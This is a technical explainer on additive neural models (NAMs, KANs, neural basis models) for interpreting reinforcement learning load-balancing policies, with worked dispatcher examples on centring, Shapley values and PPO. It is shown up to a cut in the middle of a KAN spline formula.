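# Additive neural models: splitting an output into input contributions to explain reinforcement learning policies

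## Reinforcement learning policies and the question of why they act

An additive neural model passes each input through a separate learned curve and adds up the results. Because the inputs are combined only in this sum, a reader can see how much each one contributed to a given output. Some researchers use such models to make decisions in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. They hope the engineers who run the program can then find out why it acted as it did. Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained a program of this kind to divide network traffic between two links. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) learns a curve on each of its connections, and with a single layer it is an additive model.

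### A dispatcher and two servers

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) opens with the example of a dispatcher, a small piece of software that sends each new job to one of two servers. The servers are equally fast, and each works through its own queue. Jobs arrive at random moments and vary greatly in size.

In reinforcement learning terms, the dispatcher is the agent, and the queues, the servers and the stream of jobs make up its environment. The state is the information the agent acts on, here the two queue lengths, such as (5, 2) for five jobs at server 1 and two at server 2. The action is the choice of a server. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer defines so that larger is better. Mao and colleagues set it to minus the number of jobs in the queues multiplied by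 the time since the last action, so seven jobs queued for two seconds give a reward of −14. Over a long run these penalties add up to the total time that jobs have spent in the system, so keeping them small also keeps the average completion time low.

The policy is the rule by which the agent turns the state into an action. "Join the shorter queue" is a policy, and for two equal servers it is the best one. A policy may also assign probabilities to actions. Abe and Phung-Duc (2026), in *Load balancing in parallel infinite-server queues with action delay via phase representation*, study a dispatcher that picks each server with a probability proportional to exp(−θ × its number of jobs), where θ sets how strongly the dispatcher reacts to a difference in the number of jobs. At θ = 0 it picks either server with equal probability, and as θ grows it approaches the shorter-queue rule. In state (5,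 2) with θ = 1, the formula gives server 2 the job about 95% of the time because that server has three fewer jobs.

### Load balancing and its delayed effects

The dispatcher's task is called load balancing. It involves spreading incoming work over several places that can handle it, usually to keep delays short or losses low. *Load Balancing in Compute Clusters with Delayed Feedback* (2021) gives job routing in data centres and communication over several network paths as examples. In a network, the "servers" may be links and the "jobs" may be flows of packets.

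The task is hard because the difference between a good choice and a bad one appears late. Suppose a new job arrives in state (5, 2), every job needs one second of work, no more jobs come, and the agent loses one point per second for each job still in the system. If the dispatcher picks server 1, the job counts in successive seconds are 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If it picks server 2, they are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. The penalties are the same for the first three seconds. They differ from the fourth because, if the dispatcher picked server 1, server 2 has run out of work while server 1 still has a backlog. The total penalty is 24 points for server 1 and 21 for server 2.

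The agent therefore has to aim to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from now on. Designers usually multiply each later reward by a higher power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that this keeps the sum finite over an endless run and gives more weight to near-term rewards; with γ = 0 the agent is "myopic" and tries to maximise only the immediate reward. A myopic dispatcher would rate the servers in the example above equally. With γ = 0.99 per second, server 2 is ahead by 2.88 points.

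Simple rules also stop being optimal once the servers differ. *Scalable Load Balancing in the Presence of Heterogeneous Servers* (2020) considers a dispatcher that samples a few servers at random and sends each job to the one with the shortest queue. This rule ignores server speed, so it can make the system unstable when a few fast servers hold most of the capacity. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Discrete World Models for Adaptive Load Balancing* (2025) notes that nobody knows a closed formula for the best policy in a test case with ten unequal servers at 90% load. A long job can hold up many short ones behind it, and queue length does not show which queue has the long job.

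A delay between a decision and its effect causes another problem. Abe and Phung-Duc model jobs that spend time in transit to a server, while the dispatcher counts only the jobs that have arrived. The dispatcher keeps sending jobs to a server that looks underused until those already in transit arrive, and then the imbalance reverses. In their model each server handles all its jobs at once, which makes the mathematics tractable. Suppose a job needs one unit of service time on average, its journey has two random stages averaging half a unit each, and jobs arrive at an average rate of 15 per server. Their stability condition then requires θ to be below 0.6. Above that value, a small imbalance grows in swings from one server to the other, so a dispatcher that reacts more sharply to queue lengths balances the load worse. If the journey has only one random stage, the swings always die out.

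### Actor, critic and PPO

Reinforcement learning is a way to search for the best rule when nobody can write it down. Many algorithms train two models together. The actor is the policy, which takes the state and chooses the action. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic evaluates the consequences and supplies the signal from which the actor learns. Most commonly, the critic estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state. If it estimates −22 for the state above and the dispatcher earns −21 by choosing server 2, the action did one point better than expected. This difference is the action's advantage, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. After training, the operator needs only the actor.

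Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used algorithm of this type, and Singh and colleagues chose it for their traffic agent. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set it out as a loop. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, and the actor's parameters then go through several rounds of adjustment on that one batch of experience before the agent collects a new one. Repeated adjustment on the same batch can wreck a policy, so PPO limits what the algorithm can gain from a large change. With r for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A for its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

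min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip holds r within the stated range. Let ε be 0.2, and let the dispatcher so far have picked server 2 half of the time in state (5, 2). If that choice had a positive advantage, the formula rewards a higher probability up to 0.6 and gives nothing for going further. If the advantage was negative, there is nothing more to gain below 0.4. The limit works through the incentive and does not forbid larger changes outright. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any.

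None of this guarantees that the agent finds the right rule. Mao and colleagues trained a dispatcher for two equal servers with an older actor-critic algorithm, and it struggled to learn to send jobs to the shorter queue. The jobs that arrive after a choice affect how good it looks, so a good choice can look bad if a burst of large jobs follows, and a bad one can look good in a quiet spell. When they corrected the critic's estimate for the jobs that had arrived, the training signal became 50 times less noisy and the reward in testing rose by 33%. Only the corrected agent came close to the shorter-queue rule. So even for a problem with two inputs and a one-line solution, a well-intended reward does not remove the need to inspect the learned policy.

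### Why operators ask for reasons

Singh and colleagues write that network operators hesitate to use machine learning in live networks because outages and poor performance can be very costly. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) describes more everyday problems. When a neural controller performs badly, staff struggle to find the faulty part. When they want to move a flow off a link by hand, they may not know where it can go because they do not know why the controller put it there.

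Knowing why an agent acts can also expose a design mistake. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, examined agents that receive short-term forecasts, for example of bandwidth, along with current measurements. An operator cannot tell from outside whether the forecasts influence the agent's decisions. The paper's explanation tool revealed biases in the reward that had pushed agents into counterproductive policies. A test of average performance might have shown that something was wrong, but it probably would not have identified the cause.

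Most statements about what operators want come from researchers who have an explanation method to offer. Heavy Reading's *AIOps Network Operator Survey* (2025), which covered AI in network operations broadly, gives a somewhat different picture. The operators surveyed build trust mainly by increasing automation gradually under human oversight and by using digital twins, which are simulated copies of the network. Explanations can help with this oversight, because a person overseeing an automatic dispatcher can better judge whether an odd choice was sensible if they know what it was based on.

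### What an MLP leaves unanswered

In most work of this kind the actor is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, the standard fully connected neural network. It is made of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. Schulman and colleagues used two layers of 64 units for their robot tasks. An MLP of that size for the dispatcher, with two queue lengths as input and one number for the preference between servers as output, has 4,417 weights and constants. The operator can print all of them, but they do not show which input caused a given action.

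A single unit is enough to show why. Suppose the actor's preference for server 2 is max(0, q₁ − q₂ − 1), where q₁ and q₂ are the two queue lengths. The preference is 0 when both queues are empty and 2 in state (5, 2). How much of that 2 comes from each queue depends on which queue is filled first. If queue 1 is filled first, the preference rises to 4, and filling queue 2 then lowers it to 2, so queue 1 contributes +4 and queue 2 contributes −2. If queue 2 is filled first, the preference stays at 0, and filling queue 1 then raises it to 2, so queue 1 contributes +2 and queue 2 contributes nothing. Both splits add up to 2, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either, even though the two jobs at server 2 lower the preference in one and have no effect in the other.

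A full MLP has 128 such units, and those in the second layer receive mixtures that the first layer has already transformed nonlinearly. The number of possible accounts also grows, because the ten inputs to the agent of Singh and colleagues can enter in 3,628,800 orders. An analyst can still define each input's contribution, for example by averaging over the orders, but has to choose a definition and run a separate calculation.

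### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes two broad types of explanation by when they arise. An intrinsic explanation comes from a policy that a person can read directly, such as a short set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the policy unchanged. It may rank the inputs by their influence on an action, or it may be a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy.

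When a policy is readable by construction, the operator reads the rule that actually sends the jobs. A surrogate is a separate model, so its explanation of a decision is only as good as its agreement with the original policy in that state. If the surrogate would have sent a job to server 1 but the network sent it to server 2, the surrogate doesn't explain the network's decision.

Engineers can also deploy the surrogate itself, as those at Facebook did with a policy that picks the quality of a video stream. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that they trained a neural network, fitted a linear formula to its choices and deployed the formula, giving up some performance for a policy that people could understand and maintain. They had also tried to train a linear policy directly, but to their surprise it did worse than the existing hand-written rules. A readable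 form can therefore reduce performance, and the size of the loss may depend on whether the policy has that form from the start of training or is converted to it at the end.

Additive policies are readable by construction, but few works use a similar form. Of the 54 works in Saulières's survey that learn a readable policy directly, 20 use a hierarchy of sub-policies, 10 use a decision tree, and 4 use an equation, the form closest to a sum of curves.

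### The claim of Singh and colleagues

In May 2025 Singh and colleagues argued for such a policy. They write that the structure of a KAN, which builds a function of many inputs out of functions of one input, "makes it easier to identify the contribution of each input" to the output. They add that this decomposition is particularly valuable in tasks like load balancing, because it gives "a clearer understanding of how each input shapes policy decisions".

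The general formula has two levels. It adds up curves of the inputs, passes the sums through further curves and adds the results. The trained actor has only one layer, so its score is a sum with one curve per input. The critic is an ordinary MLP, but this does not affect how decisions are interpreted because the critic is not used to make them.

The first sentence concerns the model and can largely be settled mathematically, by checking whether the structure assigns each input a definite share of the output. The second concerns people and networks. For the dispatcher in state (5, 2), it means that an operator who sees each queue's share better understands why the job went to server 2 and can perhaps predict where the next one will go.

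## How a sum splits an output into contributions

School algebra is enough to check the mathematical half of this claim. An additive model computes a score as

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs and b is a constant. Each f is a shape function, a curve that turns the value of one input into one term of the sum. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, trace such models back to statistical work of the 1980s, which built the curves from smooth pieces called splines. Later versions use decision trees or neural networks, and their curves can also jump.

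If x₁ changes from 2 to 5 while the other inputs stay fixed, only the first term changes, so the score changes by f₁(5) − f₁(2) whatever the values of the other inputs. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) write in *Neural Additive Models* that the impact of an input "does not rely on the other features". Additive models are the only models with this property. We can reach any state from a fixed starting state by changing one input at a time. If no input's effect depends on the others, the change in score at each step depends only on the input being changed. Adding these changes to the starting score gives a constant plus one function of each input, which is an additive model.

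### Centring and the reference

The value of a single term means little by itself. Anyone can add 100 to f₁ and subtract 100 from f₂ without changing any score, as Zhang, Martinelli and John point out. The difference between a term's current value and its value in some reference situation does have a meaning, because the 100 cancels out. This difference is the input's contribution:

contribution of xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − reference value of fᵢ

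The reference is usually an average. Agarwal and colleagues subtract each curve's mean over the training data, which is called centring, and add a single constant, b, to the sum to restore the average. Every curve then averages zero, b is the average score, and the value of each term is its contribution. The reference can also be a particular state, such as two empty queues. In both cases, the reference score plus all the contributions equals the current score exactly. Centring determines only the constants, and the shapes of the curves may also be uncertain when inputs vary together.

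### The dispatcher's score

Take the dispatcher again, with qA and qB jobs queued at its two equally fast servers, A and B. Its score for server A is

score = 0.4(qB − qA)

and this score is the log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. The policy is the rule of Abe and Phung-Duc with θ = 0.4. It is additive, with −0.4qA and 0.4qB as its shape functions and b = 0.

Suppose the operator has logged four states, with (qA, qB) equal to (1, 5), (2, 4), (2, 7) and (7, 4). The average queues are 3 at A and 5 at B, which gives a reference score of 0.4 × (5 − 3) = 0.8, a mild preference for A. In the last state the calculation is

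contribution of qA = −0.4 × (7 − 3) = −1.6

contribution of qB = 0.4 × (4 − 5) = −0.4

score = 0.8 − 1.6 − 0.4 = −1.2

The dispatcher now prefers B. Four fifths of the change comes from A's queue, which is four jobs longer than usual, and the rest comes from B's queue, which is one job shorter than usual.

With empty queues as the reference, the same decision splits into a reference score of 0, a contribution of −2.8 from qA and a contribution of +1.6 from qB, which again total −1.2. The contribution of qB has changed sign because four jobs at B are fewer than usual, which counts against A, but more than none, which counts in A's favour. A statement such as "queue B pushed the job towards B" is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference.

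When a term's curve bends, "the average" can mean either the curve's average value or its value at the average input. Centring uses the curve's average value. Suppose the term for A's queue is −0.1qA², and the queue is empty half of the time and holds six jobs the other half. The curve's average value is −1.8, but its value at the average queue of three is −0.9. At a queue of four, the term is −1.6, so the queue's contribution is +0.2 relative to the curve's average value and −0.7 relative to its value at the average queue.

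### From the score to the action

The dispatcher acts on a probability, which an output function computes from the score. Here the output function is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)). The reference score of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.69 for server A, and the current score of −1.2 becomes 0.23. The probability has fallen by 0.46, which raises the question of how much of the fall is due to each queue.

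How much of the fall in probability each queue accounts for depends on which queue changes first. If qA changes first, the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.31, and the change in qB then lowers it to 0.23, so qB accounts for 0.08. If qB changes first, the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.60, so qB accounts for 0.09. The order matters because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, and the first change determines where on the curve the second one starts.

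The effect can be much larger than this difference of 0.01, which would not matter to an operator. A contribution of −0.4 lowers the probability by 0.10 if it takes the score from 0.2 to −0.2, but by less than 0.01 if it takes the score from 4 to 3.6. Agarwal and colleagues' remark that an input's impact does not rely on the others therefore holds for the score but not for the probability. The sign of a contribution still shows whether it raises or lowers the probability, because the logistic function always rises with the score. Each contribution also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, regardless of the other contributions. The reference odds of A are 2.23 to 1. The contribution of qA multiplies them by 0.20 and that of qB by 0.67, in either order, which leaves 0.30 to 1.

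The contributions start from a reference probability of 0.69, which corresponds to the average score of 0.8 over the four logged states. But the average of the four probabilities is 0.66, and an operator who compares a decision with "how often A usually gets the job" is thinking of 0.66.

Some models have no output function, so their contributions are exact for the output itself. Agarwal and colleagues trained an additive model to predict American consumers' credit scores, and the model's sum is the predicted score. For one applicant with a low score, the main factors were having 57 credit agreements and still owing 68% of the original amount on instalment loans. Each contribution is in the same unit as the predicted score.

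Clamping, which cuts a score off at fixed limits, causes the same problem more abruptly. Suppose the dispatcher sends A a fraction of the incoming work equal to 0.5 + 0.1(qB − qA), clamped to lie between 0 and 1. At the average queues, the fraction is 0.7. With one job at A and eight at B, qA contributes +0.2 and qB +0.3, so the score is 1.2 and the action is 1. If qA changes first, the fraction rises to 0.9 and then to 1, so qA accounts for 0.2 of the increase. If qB changes first, the fraction reaches 1 before qA changes, so qA accounts for none of it. As long as the score stays between the limits, the contributions to the score are also exact contributions to the action. The function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, flattens gradually, so its distortion is small near zero and grows as the output approaches either limit.

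### Several actions

An additive policy for a dispatcher with three servers computes one score per server, using a separate curve for each combination of input and server. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all three. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, prove that adding the same function of an input to every score changes no probability, because the extra factor cancels in the division. They draw six three-class models that make identical predictions even though their curves look entirely different, some all rising and some all falling.

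Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the curve for one action can be misleading on its own. Suppose all three scores are 0, so each server has a probability of 0.33. Then a large job arrives, and because server C is the fastest, the job's size raises C's score by 3, A's by 1 and B's by 0. The contribution to A's score is positive, yet A's probability falls to 0.11. The operator can still say exactly that A is now 2.7 times as likely as B, because the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their scores, which is itself a sum of contributions. With only two actions, the single difference is the log-odds from the earlier example.

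Comparing every class with a single base class can hide differences between the other classes, as Zhang and colleagues found with a model of nearly four million births in the United States. Its twelve classes were survival and eleven categories of death. Curves drawn relative to survival suggested that a low birth weight raised the risk of almost every cause of death in much the same way, and a medical expert questioned why the causes did not differ more. For each input, they then added the same function to the curves of all twelve classes, chosen so that each curve rises and falls with the average probability of its class. The predictions stayed the same, but the new curves showed that the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in an accident.

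### When the order matters in the score itself

In the dispatcher example, the order in which the inputs changed affected their contributions only after the output function. When the score isn't additive, the order can affect contributions to the score itself, as it did for the single MLP unit in the previous section. A simpler example is the score x₁ × x₂, which rises from 0 to 6 between a reference of (0, 0) and a current state of (2, 3). If x₁ changes first, the score stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets credit for all 6. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets all 6. The order matters because the inputs interact, so one more unit of x₁ adds 3 when x₂ is 3 and nothing when x₂ is 0.

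The Shapley value settles the dispute by averaging over all orders. It comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its members. For a model with n inputs, let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are known and the others are hidden. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when i becomes known after the inputs in S. The first is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i, so these weights add up to 1. With two inputs there are two orders, and in the product x₁ gains 0 in one and 6 in the other. Its Shapley value is 3, and so is that of x₂. For the MLP unit, which gave +4 and −2 in one order and +2 and 0 in the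 other, the averages are +3 and −1.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) write in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that satisfies three conditions together. Inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares, an input that never adds anything gets zero, and each input's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for the separate models. Kumar and colleagues doubt that these conditions capture what people want from an explanation. One reason for doubt is that in a product of ten inputs measured from zero, each input gets a tenth of the output, whether its value is 2 or 200.

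### Where the two definitions agree

To compute v(S), an analyst must decide how to hide inputs. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) distinguishes three common choices. The analyst can set the hidden inputs to fixed reference values, draw them at random from the data regardless of the known inputs, or draw them from cases that match the known inputs. With either of the last two, the analyst then averages the output over the draws.

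With draws that ignore the known inputs, an additive model gives

v(S) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) for known inputs + Σ average of fⱼ for hidden inputs

When input i becomes known, fᵢ(xᵢ) replaces the average of fᵢ in the sum, and the other terms stay the same. The output therefore changes by the centred contribution, whichever set S of inputs was already known. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over all S, with weights that sum to 1, so it equals the centred contribution. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) uses the same step for linear models, a special case of additive models.

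*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, a widely used set of methods for estimating Shapley values of model predictions, also covers the linear case. An input with weight w contributes w times the difference between its value and its average, as each queue does in the dispatcher. The paper's formula uses the model's constant b as the starting point, which is correct only if the weighted averages of the inputs sum to zero. In the dispatcher, b is 0, but the contributions of −1.6 and −0.4 give the right score only when added to the average score of 0.8.

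The proof does not require independent inputs, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when long queues at A tend to coincide with long queues at B. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the equality for inputs with any degree of dependence, provided that the draws do not depend on the known inputs. Their result is limited to independent inputs only for draws that match the known ones, although Enouen and Liu describe the work as limited to independent inputs in general.

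Bordt and von Luxburg show with a small example why matching draws break the equality. Let the score be x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. In state (1, 0) the contributions are 1 and 0, but the Shapley values with matching draws are 1.4 and −0.4. Knowing that x₁ is 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.8, and x₁ receives credit for that increase. The actual value of x₂ is 0, which is below 0.8, so x₂ gets a negative share even though it is exactly at its average. This share reflects how the inputs predict each other in the data, which may confuse someone who wants to know how the policy computes its score.

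Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of draw a catch-22. Draws that match the known inputs require a model of how all the inputs are related, while draws that ignore them can produce combinations that never occur, where a neural network's output may be arbitrary. An additive score avoids the second problem because it evaluates each input's curve separately, at values that input does take.

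Shapley values also take less work to compute for an additive policy. With ten inputs, an exact calculation for a general policy involves 1,024 sets of known inputs, and most of them need an average over many draws of the unknown inputs. An additive policy needs only ten values, one from each input's curve. Bordt and von Luxburg checked that Shapley values match the curves in practice by training an additive model on census data about commuting and running a standard SHAP program on it. The estimates for the input they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

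### Shapley values of any model

The more general result of Bordt and von Luxburg links Shapley values to additive models even when the model under study has interactions. Any function can be written as a constant, plus one term for each input, plus one for each pair, one for each group of three and so on. The chosen way of hiding inputs fixes these terms. The term for one input is v({i}) − v(∅), where ∅ means that no input is known. The term for a pair is what remains of their joint effect after their separate effects:

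v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

Interactions among larger groups are also divided equally among their members. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the Shapley value of an input is its own term, plus half of every pair term it belongs to, plus a third of every three-input term it belongs to, and so on. Game theorists call such a term a dividend, and *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) uses the same name for the terms of a model. When there are no interactions, only the input's own term is left, which gives the equality above.

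With (0, 0) as the reference, the product x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) has no single-input terms and a pair term of 6, which is split equally to give each input a Shapley value of 3. With (1, 1) as the reference, the output starts at 1, the single-input terms are 1 and 2, and the pair term is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the Shapley values are 2 and 3. Changing the reference shifts each contribution by a constant in an additive model, but for this product it also changes how much of the output counts as interaction.

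Dividing an interaction equally among its inputs loses information. With (0, 0) as the reference, the additive function 1.5x₁ + x₂ and the product x₁x₂ both give each input a Shapley value of 3 at (2, 3). If x₂ then drops to 0, the additive function falls to 3 and the product falls to 0. An operator who has only the two Shapley values cannot tell which will happen. An input can even have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions, if its shares of them cancel out. Enouen and Liu prove a related theorem for matching draws, which states that Shapley values determine a function completely only if it has no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg address the loss by reporting the pair terms, or terms up to some larger group size, alongside the single-input terms. If the model has no interactions beyond that size, these extended values determine it completely.

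This is relevant to the claim of Singh and colleagues. Shapley values for an MLP policy also add up to the output, but in an additive policy each contribution comes from a curve the operator can plot. The same curve shows how the next change in that input will affect the score, whatever the other inputs are.

### Importance over many states

Contributions explain one decision. To rank the inputs of a policy as a whole, an analyst needs a summary over many states. The plain average of centred contributions is useless, because centring makes it zero for every input. Zhang, Martinelli and John describe a common solution, an importance score that averages the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs:

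importance of xᵢ = average over the states of | fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ |

For the dispatcher, the four logged states give these contributions:

| Queues at A and B | Contribution of qA | Contribution of qB | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | +0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 7 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 and 4 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The importance of qA is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.6)/4 = 0.8, and that of qB is 0.4. But the policy is equally sensitive to both queues, since adding or removing one job at either server changes the score by 0.4. Queue A ranks higher only because its length varied more in the log. The ranking could reverse in another week even if the policy stayed the same.

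The choice of states matters especially in reinforcement learning, because the states an agent visits depend on what it does. A dispatcher that balances well keeps both queues near their usual lengths, so the importance scores shrink. Rare events also barely affect the average. Suppose an input contributes nothing in 999 states and lowers the score by 10 in the thousandth. The plotted curve shows the drop, but the input's importance is only about 0.02, although it may decide the action in the one state where the operator most wants an explanation.

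## Networks that learn one curve per input

The dispatcher's curves so far were mostly straight lines with known slopes. In a real task, nobody knows the right curves in advance, so a learning algorithm has to find them. Methods differ in how they build a curve, and the choice of method affects the plots an operator reads.

### From splines to neural additive models

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani used splines as the curves of a generalized additive model, in work that *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2024) dates to 1990. The model is "generalized" because the sum of the curves may pass through an output function such as the logistic.

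Backfitting, the traditional way to fit such a model, adjusts one curve at a time. Suppose the correct value for some case is 10, the model's sum is 7, and the first curve supplies 2 of that 7. The other terms supply 5, so the first curve's target is the remaining 5. The algorithm fits the first curve to such targets over all cases, does the same for the next curve, and keeps cycling through the curves until they stop changing.

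Smooth splines can miss real jumps in the data. From 2012, researchers also built the curves from boosted decision trees, which are long sequences of small trees, each correcting part of the error left by the trees before it. These models, called explainable boosting machines (EBMs), can fit jumps, but Agarwal and colleagues write that an accurate EBM needs millions of trees for each curve. They instead used a neural network for each curve and called the result a neural additive model (NAM).

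### Inside a NAM

A NAM has a small, separate subnetwork for each input. In one of the two designs that Agarwal and colleagues tested, each subnetwork takes one number, passes it through three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and returns one number. Each has 6,401 weights and constants, more than the whole MLP described earlier for the dispatcher. Its units mix their inputs as an MLP's do, but those inputs all come from the same queue length. The output therefore depends only on that queue length, and anyone can plot it without understanding the units.

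Gradient descent trains all the subnetworks together, changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Since the score is a plain sum, raising any subnetwork's output by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, so every subnetwork receives the same error signal. If sending a job to server A in state (2, 7) turns out better than expected, PPO raises the score for A, which raises the curve for queue A near a length of 2 and the curve for queue B near a length of 7. Over many states, the increases and decreases at a given queue length add together, so opposing changes cancel out.

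The practical reason to prefer a NAM to an EBM as an actor is that PPO requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the policy, which is possible with a NAM but not with an EBM's decision trees. Agarwal and colleagues relied on the same property outside reinforcement learning when they used a NAM to set the parameters of a second model, which predicted the risk of death for Covid-19 patients under different treatments. They trained the two models together on data from more than 3,000 patients.

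When a model needs several outputs, such as one score for each of three servers, Agarwal and colleagues give each input more than one subnetwork, and each output takes its own weighted sum of them. This sum is a single curve for each input and output, which the operator can plot without examining the subnetworks. Each input can have fewer subnetworks than there are outputs, in which case the outputs use the same subnetworks to represent the patterns they have in common.

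*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) describes an arrangement with one curve per input and one multiplier per output, which takes less computation but is more restrictive. If the curve for queue A falls steadily in the score for server A, it has to rise or fall steadily in the score for server B too. It cannot stay flat up to five jobs and then jump.

### The choice of activation

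Each unit's activation, a fixed function, influences how jagged the curves can become. The usual choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which gives smooth-looking curves. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether it could also fit a jagged one. They placed 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and used that probability to draw 100 yes-or-no labels per point. A network with 1,024 ReLU units, trained for 10,000 passes over the data, still produced a fairly smooth curve that missed most of the jumps.

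They therefore proposed a unit that computes

f( e^w × (x − b) )

where w and b are learned and f is a ReLU capped at a fixed height. With w = 4 the slope is about 55, so a unit capped at 1 climbs from 0 to 1 while x increases by 0.018. The test points were 0.02 apart, so one such unit can step up between two neighbours. An ordinary unit would need a weight of 55 to do the same. Networks of the new units fitted the jagged data much better, but they need strong measures against overfitting because they can follow noise just as easily.

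NAMs with the two kinds of unit predicted deaths about equally well on records of intensive-care patients, but the new units gave visibly jumpier curves. So if a policy's curve jumps at six jobs, an operator can't tell from good performance alone whether the jump reflects the task or the activation. As a partial check, Agarwal and colleagues train many NAMs, draw all their curves on top of each other and shade the background by the amount of data. The shape is more credible where the curves agree and data are plentiful.

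The NAM was about as accurate as an unrestricted network in two of four comparisons. For deaths in intensive care and for financial fraud, its score was within 0.002 of the network's on a scale from 0 to 1. Its error was 5% higher for credit scores and 14% higher for Californian house prices, perhaps because identifying a neighbourhood requires both latitude and longitude.

### Shared curves and selected inputs

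Radenovic and colleagues found that NAM curves often diverge between training runs that differ only in their random starting weights, especially where data are sparse. They blame the large number of parameters. Their neural basis model uses one network for all inputs, which takes in a single number x and returns the values of B basis functions h₁(x) to h_B(x). Each input's curve is a weighted sum of these:

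fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ_B h_B(xᵢ)

Suppose there are two basis functions, x and x², and queue B has the weights 0.1 and 0.05. With four jobs at B, its term is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, regardless of how many jobs are at queue A. The score remains additive because the shared network processes each input separately.

With 100 basis functions and 100 inputs, the model has about 73,000 parameters, compared with 640,000 for a NAM. The difference mostly disappears for a small policy. With ten inputs, as in the agent of Singh and colleagues, the model has 63,830 parameters and a NAM has 64,020. The model's steadier curves might still be useful, since an explanation that changes with the random seed is hard to trust.

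Zhang, Barr and Paisley use a fixed set of about 100 cosine waves and learn only their weights, which takes roughly 1,000 parameters for ten inputs. When the task is prediction by least squares or logistic regression, the fit does not depend on the starting weights. This guarantee does not apply to PPO, which has a different objective and gathers new data each time the policy changes.

Some tasks have too many inputs to plot, or need terms that take two inputs at once. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, and Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* that models with a term for every pair could not run on more than 100 inputs. Their method fixes the number of curves in advance and selects the inputs during training. Each curve starts with a weighted mixture of all inputs. Training then gradually lowers a setting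 called the temperature, which concentrates the weight on one input, and at the end each curve keeps only the input with the largest weight.

The curves have clear meanings only after this last step, because until then each one mixes inputs. Kishimoto and colleagues tested the method on classification tasks with 500 to 5,000 inputs, where it matched or beat other additive models. A ten-input policy has only 45 pairs of inputs, so the amount of computation matters less, but an operator might still prefer to read four curves instead of ten.

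### A KAN layer and a spline by hand

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, put a learned curve on every connection and let the units only add. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m curves, and output j is

yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

Each curve is the sum of a fixed function and a spline, with a learned weight on each:

φ(x) = w_b × x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s × [c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …]

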